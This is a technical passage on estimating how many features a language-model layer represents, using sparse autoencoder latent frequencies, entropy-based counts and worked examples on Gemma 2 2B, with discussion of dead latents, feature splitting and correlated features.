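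Liu and colleagues demonstrated the clearest effect of the optimizer by deliberately varying the weight decay. With 1,000 features and a width of 100, this change alone can move a model from representing about 100 features to nearly all of them. A trained model that doesn't represent its rare features may therefore have had enough width to do so.

Guo and colleagues' training setup and results make it less likely that the transition at the critical width is an accident of optimization. They used no weight decay, and every direction started with length one. The number of represented features hardly varied across ten random seeds, didn't change with longer training, and matched the number that minimizes their approximate loss. The optimizer could still contribute, because once a feature's direction has shrunk to almost nothing and its bias is negative, its output is zero on every input, so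 its output error provides no gradient to bring it back. They observe this in the biases of ignored features, which stay negative when a small positive value would be slightly better.

The order in which features gain directions depends on the loss. If training divided each feature's squared error by its frequency, ignoring a rare feature would add about as much to the loss as ignoring a moderately common one. False alarms for rare features would also increase the loss much more than they do without this weighting. The critical width under squared error is therefore the width at which representing the rarest features starts to lower squared error, and a different loss could change it without changing what the layer can store.

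## Estimating the count for a language-model layer

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers must estimate both the features and their frequencies. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder computes one number for each of many candidate features, called latents, and sets most of these numbers to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining latent's direction by its number and adds the results to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. The full set of directions, called the dictionary, is usually many times larger than the layer's width.

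Latents are only candidate features. Shi and colleagues point out that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't show that the latents match anything the network uses.

With that caution, an estimate for a real layer takes six steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on a large sample of text and record how often each latent is active. This gives the frequencies p_i.
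2. Add up the frequencies to get K, the mean number of active latents. Record how much the number active varies between tokens as well.
3. Rank the latents by frequency and fit a power law, checking the most common and the rarest latents separately.
4. Choose a success criterion and a decoder.
5. Compute the width that these frequencies require, or fix the width and solve for the number of features.
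6. Repeat with other dictionaries and other assumptions, and report the range.

### A worked example with Gemma 2 2B

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the second layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions. Each autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every token: 64 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 128 in one of 32,768, and 256 in one of 65,536. On 100,000 new tokens, the latents' frequencies approximately followed power laws with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, with smaller exponents for larger dictionaries. The power law fits only the middle of the frequency ranking, and the rarest latents are rarer than it predicts.

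The next table compares the smallest and largest dictionaries, using exponents of 1.20 and 1.00. Peter and Søgaard report the fits but not the individual frequencies, so the calculation reconstructs them from the power law, capping each at 1 and choosing the scale so that they add up to K. With these frequencies, 29 latents in the largest dictionary are active on every token, and the rarest is active on one token in 2,200.

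| | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number active, K | 64 | 256 |
| Effective number of features, M | 880 | 7,800 |
| Entropy of the support, in nats | 212 | 1,080 |
| Width at the entropy limit, 8 bits per dimension | 39 | 196 |
| Width for ordinary ℓ1 | 410 | 1,660 |
| Width for weighted ℓ1 | 220 | 1,080 |
| Width for probes with halfway thresholds | 5,500 | 20,500 |
| Width for the best one-step probes | 1,200 | 6,400 |
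| Actual width | 2,304 | 2,304 |

The ℓ1 rows assume a decoder that allows only nonnegative strengths, since strengths in these autoencoders are never negative. Both probe rows allow at most one false alarm per ten true occurrences of the rarest latent. The best one-step probes also have separate thresholds, a recall of at least 90%, and directions perpendicular to those of the most common latents.

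A decoder that solves an optimization problem could recover more features than either dictionary contains. With K = 256 and α = 1, weighted ℓ1 minimization could in principle recover about 30 million features from 2,304 dimensions, compared with about 380,000 if all features were equally frequent. These counts assume no noise. If the noise in each dimension were as strong as the signal, the entropy limit for the larger dictionary would be about 3,100 dimensions, more than the layer has.

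For one-step probes, the layer is wide enough for the dictionary of 16,384 latents but only about a third as wide as the dictionary of 65,536 requires. This looks odd, because an autoencoder's encoder is itself a one-step readout, and it computes all 65,536 latents from the same 2,304 dimensions.

The explanation may be that the measured frequencies include the encoder's own mistakes. A latent counts as active whenever the encoder selects it, even if the corresponding feature is absent, and this encoder must select 256 latents even on a token with far fewer features. If only about 80 features were active per token, the best one-step probes could read 65,536 features from 2,304 dimensions. The formulas could also be too pessimistic for this layer, since they assume random directions, independent features and equal strengths.

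The result is less sensitive to the exact shape of the distribution. If no latent in the largest dictionary were active on more than half of all tokens, the entropy would be about 10% higher. If the rarest half of the dictionary never fired and the other latents fired more often to compensate, it would be about 10% lower. The results for the two dictionaries differ by a factor of five, mostly because one has four times as many active latents.

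### K is partly a choice

The people who train an autoencoder usually choose how many latents will be active. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets targets of 80 and 160 active latents for models in the Qwen3 family. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses targets from 10 to 150. An estimate of K taken from one of these autoencoders therefore mostly reflects the target set in training.

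A better estimate needs evidence about which target suits the layer. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) projects activations onto the latents' directions and examines the spread of the projections. If the target is wrong, latents mix correlated features and the projections spread widely around zero. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the spread is wide at 10 and 2,000 active latents and much narrower at 200. The paper suggests that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, so no single target may suit all of them.

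A K near 200 would put that layer closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left. But the worked example uses an earlier layer of the model, where K could be different.

The most common latents also need a separate check. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. The reconstructed power law for the largest dictionary implies about 295 dense latents, which account for 38% of all activity. If the actual histogram shows far fewer, the power law overstates the inequality at the top of the distribution, and the calculation should use the measured frequencies there. McDougall and colleagues train with a penalty on high-frequency latents, so their dictionaries may contain fewer of these latents than the layer has common features.

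### Errors in the measured frequencies

Suppose the true features are those of the running example, with α = 1, a million features and K = 10. The table shows the results that various imperfect measurements would give, calculated with the entropy formula for independent features.

| Measurement | K | M | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 10,900 | 79 |
| All features in the dictionary, 100,000 tokens | 10 | 7,900 | 76 |
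| Only the 65,536 most common features in the dictionary | 8.1 | 2,300 | 53 |
| Each feature split between two latents | 10 | 21,800 | 87 |
| Each feature copied by two latents | 20 | 21,800 | 159 |

A sample of 100,000 tokens would miss about 783,000 of the million features. A feature of frequency p goes unseen in N tokens with probability about exp(−Np), which is 93% for the rarest feature. The unseen features account for 15% of all activity, but the entropy estimate falls by only 4%. The estimate of K stays correct on average because the features that appear are slightly overcounted on average. With ten million tokens, only about 110 features would remain unseen.

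Counting the features that appear exactly once can reveal this problem. Dividing that count by the number of tokens gives the Good–Turing estimate of how many activations per token come from unseen features. Here about 150,000 features would appear once, which gives the correct figure of 1.5.

More text doesn't help with features that have no latent. A dictionary of 65,536 latents that perfectly captured the most common features would miss a third of the entropy, and the Good–Turing estimate would not reveal the loss. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) assumes that dictionaries for language models are smaller than the true number of features. To reproduce this shortfall, it recommends training autoencoders with 4,096 latents on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. None of the designs tested recovers the features perfectly, even though the data exactly match the assumed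 sum of directions.

Comparing several dictionary sizes at the same K can reveal missing features. If M and the entropy keep rising as the dictionary grows, the tail is probably incomplete. But the rise could also come from splitting, where several latents divide one feature between them. If every feature splits in two, as when "dog" becomes "large dog" and "small dog", M doubles while K stays the same. The higher count is an error if the network doesn't use the finer distinction. If two latents always fire together, the second one raises the measured entropy without adding information.

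He et al. suggest that splitting is one reason why dictionaries of 65,000 latents trained on attention outputs recover their model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000. They also mention absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Absorption makes the general feature look rarer than it is.

Splitting a feature across several latents can reduce the loss most when the feature is common. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that one latent can represent only roughly, such as a position on a curve. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as n^(−β) when it is given n latents. The best dictionary of size N then gives more latents to common features, and if α is greater than 1 + β, the number of distinct features it represents grows only as N^((1+β)/α). At α =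 1.5 and β = 0.2, doubling the dictionary size increases that number by 74%. The exponents that Peter and Søgaard measured could exceed 1 + β only if β were below 0.2.

Some latents never fire. These dead latents add nothing to the measured entropy, but they cause an error if the calculation uses the full dictionary size as m. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents with about 20 active per token. In these dictionaries, 22% of latents are alive if each has its own learned threshold, and 90% are alive if the autoencoder keeps the 20 strongest. The same layer would therefore seem to have about 14,000 or 59,000 features, depending on the autoencoder.

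A larger dictionary may mostly add dead latents. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), tripling the dictionary for a layer of Qwen3-8B raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live latents grew by only about 40%. A different rule for scoring latents left 28.2% dead in the smaller dictionary. *Size Doesn't Matter* concludes that the dead latents result from the scoring rule rather than a lack of capacity.

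*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models. Identical autoencoders had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. A large constant offset in the activations makes most latents either always on or never on, which can distort both ends of the frequency distribution. Subtracting the average activation before training reduces this distortion.

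### An entropy count weighted by strength

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also count features with entropy, but they weight each latent by its total strength. Latent i's share is

s_i = (the sum of |z_i| over all tokens) / (the sum of |z_j| over all latents j and all tokens),

where z_i is the latent's strength on a given token. Their effective number of features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, with values above 1 indicating superposition. They justify the weighting by the ℓ1 penalty in their autoencoders, which charges for total strength, so that each latent has to earn its share by improving the reconstruction.

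A count based on frequency, M, gives every activation of a latent the same weight, while F also weights by strength. Suppose one latent is active on 10% of tokens with a strength of 1, and another on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10. Their strength-weighted shares are equal, so F is 2, but their frequencies differ by a factor of ten, so M is 1.36. M is the right count for calculating how much information the support contains, since the support doesn't depend on strengths. F also changes if a latent's strength doubles while its direction vector is halved in length, even though the layer's activations stay the same.

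The difference may be small for Gemma 2 2B. Peter and Søgaard found exponents between 1.03 and 1.27 for latents' mean squared strength over all tokens, only slightly larger than the exponents for frequency. If latents rank in roughly the same order on both measures, common latents are only a little stronger than rare ones when active.

Bereska and colleagues tested their measure on 100 toy models that store 20 features in five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They measured superposition from each model's weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on its activations and calculated F. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.94, which shows that F ranks the models correctly but doesn't establish that the count itself is right. An alternative based on the squared lengths of the autoencoder's directions failed, giving ratios between 0.1 and 0.7 where the expected values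 were between 1 and 4.

They also checked whether F keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger. In small networks trained on a parity task, F levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F grew at every size they tried. They attribute this growth to splitting.

For Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 dimensions per layer, they used existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents. The highest count was in an early MLP layer (MLP layers process each token separately), and the lowest counts were in attention layers. In that MLP layer, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, while F was 5,600 according to the text and 10,000 according to a figure caption. Only 10,000 fits their statement that the layer has about 20 times as many effective features as neurons.

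They describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This is hard to reconcile with the geometry of independent features. In the running example at α = 1, the effective number is 10,900, but a million features can't all have perpendicular directions in 10,900 dimensions. The information in the support also depends on K, the average number of active features. With 5,600 effective features, it is about 73 nats when K is 10 and 503 nats when K is 100.

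The ratio of effective features to width also depends on the autoencoder. For the Gemma layer, M divided by 2,304 is 0.4 with the smaller dictionary, which indicates no superposition, and 3.4 with the larger one, which indicates a good deal. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that absolute counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

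### When features occur together

The entropy formula assumes independent features, and correlation always lowers the true total. For example, suppose a general feature is active on 1% of inputs, and a more specific one is active on 10% of those inputs and no others. Treating them as independent assigns 0.0079 nats to the specific feature, but it adds only 0.0033 nats, because the absence of the general feature already rules it out on 99% of inputs.

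Correlation can also increase the width a layer needs, because it can make the number of active features vary more. Suppose the million features in the running example at α = 0 are split into two topics of 500,000 each. One input in five is about topic A and has 25 active features on average, all from A. The rest are about topic B and have 6.25 on average, all from B. Within each topic, the features are independent. Every feature still has a frequency of 0.00001, and K is still 10.

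| | Independent features | Two topics |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the support, in nats | 125 | 116 |
| Variance of the number active | 10 | 66 |
| Limit k that covers 99% of inputs | 18 | 33 |
| k log(m/k) | 197 | 341 |
| k² compared with independent features | 1 | 3.4 |

The entropy falls by 7% because the first active feature reveals the topic, which rules out half of the others. But the limit on the number of active features nearly doubles, so the required width grows by a factor of 1.7 for ℓ1 minimization and 3.4 for probes that must work on every support. By the ℓ1 formula, an average input about topic A needs roughly 390 dimensions if the decoder ignores the topic and 360 if it uses it, compared with 170 for an average input with independent features.

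Measured frequencies can't reveal any of this, since they are the same in both columns. A simple check is to compare the variance of the number of active latents with the sum of p_i(1 − p_i), its value under independence. But some autoencoders suppress this variation. Peter and Søgaard's autoencoders activate exactly the same number of latents on every token. The penalty in *Gemma Scope 2* grows with the squared difference between the number active on an input and the target, so it also discourages variation. An autoencoder with learned thresholds and a penalty only on the average number would be better for this check.

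If the autoencoder provides only frequencies, a simulation can add plausible correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw correlated normal random numbers, one per feature, and activate feature i when its number exceeds a cutoff set so that this happens with probability p_i. Each feature keeps its frequency, but the number of active features varies more between inputs when the correlations are mostly positive. Their benchmark also includes hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is.

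Interference between correlated features can also be useful. The autoencoder in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto and colleagues, reconstructs which of 10,000 words appear in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occur together have similar directions, so each raises the other's readout. For example, "December" helps the model reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel and don't cause a false positive.

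If the features are so correlated that all their combinations lie in a space of at most d dimensions, a linear decoder can reconstruct every feature perfectly from d dimensions, however many features there are. Real text only comes close to this, so the model still needs a ReLU and a negative bias to remove the remaining interference. For the twelve months, for example, a linear decoder explains 98% of the variance, although none of their directions is perpendicular to all the others.

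Weight decay favours this arrangement because the squared lengths of the directions have a smaller total. That total is about d if the model uses the correlations, but about the number of represented features if it relies on filtering out interference. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, the totals are about 200 and 10,000. In the trained models, related words form clear clusters at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800, and adding weight decay at 800 brings the clusters back. Elhage and colleagues had already seen some correlated features merge into one in their toy models, which is a cruder way to save width.

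The drawback is that the model partly guesses rare words from their context. Prieto and colleagues find that "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. The model explains more than half of the variance of each of these words in ordinary passages, but almost none when the word is the only one active. The surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles". The word therefore counts as fairly well stored if the criterion averages over ordinary text, but as missing if the layer has to represent it regardless of context.
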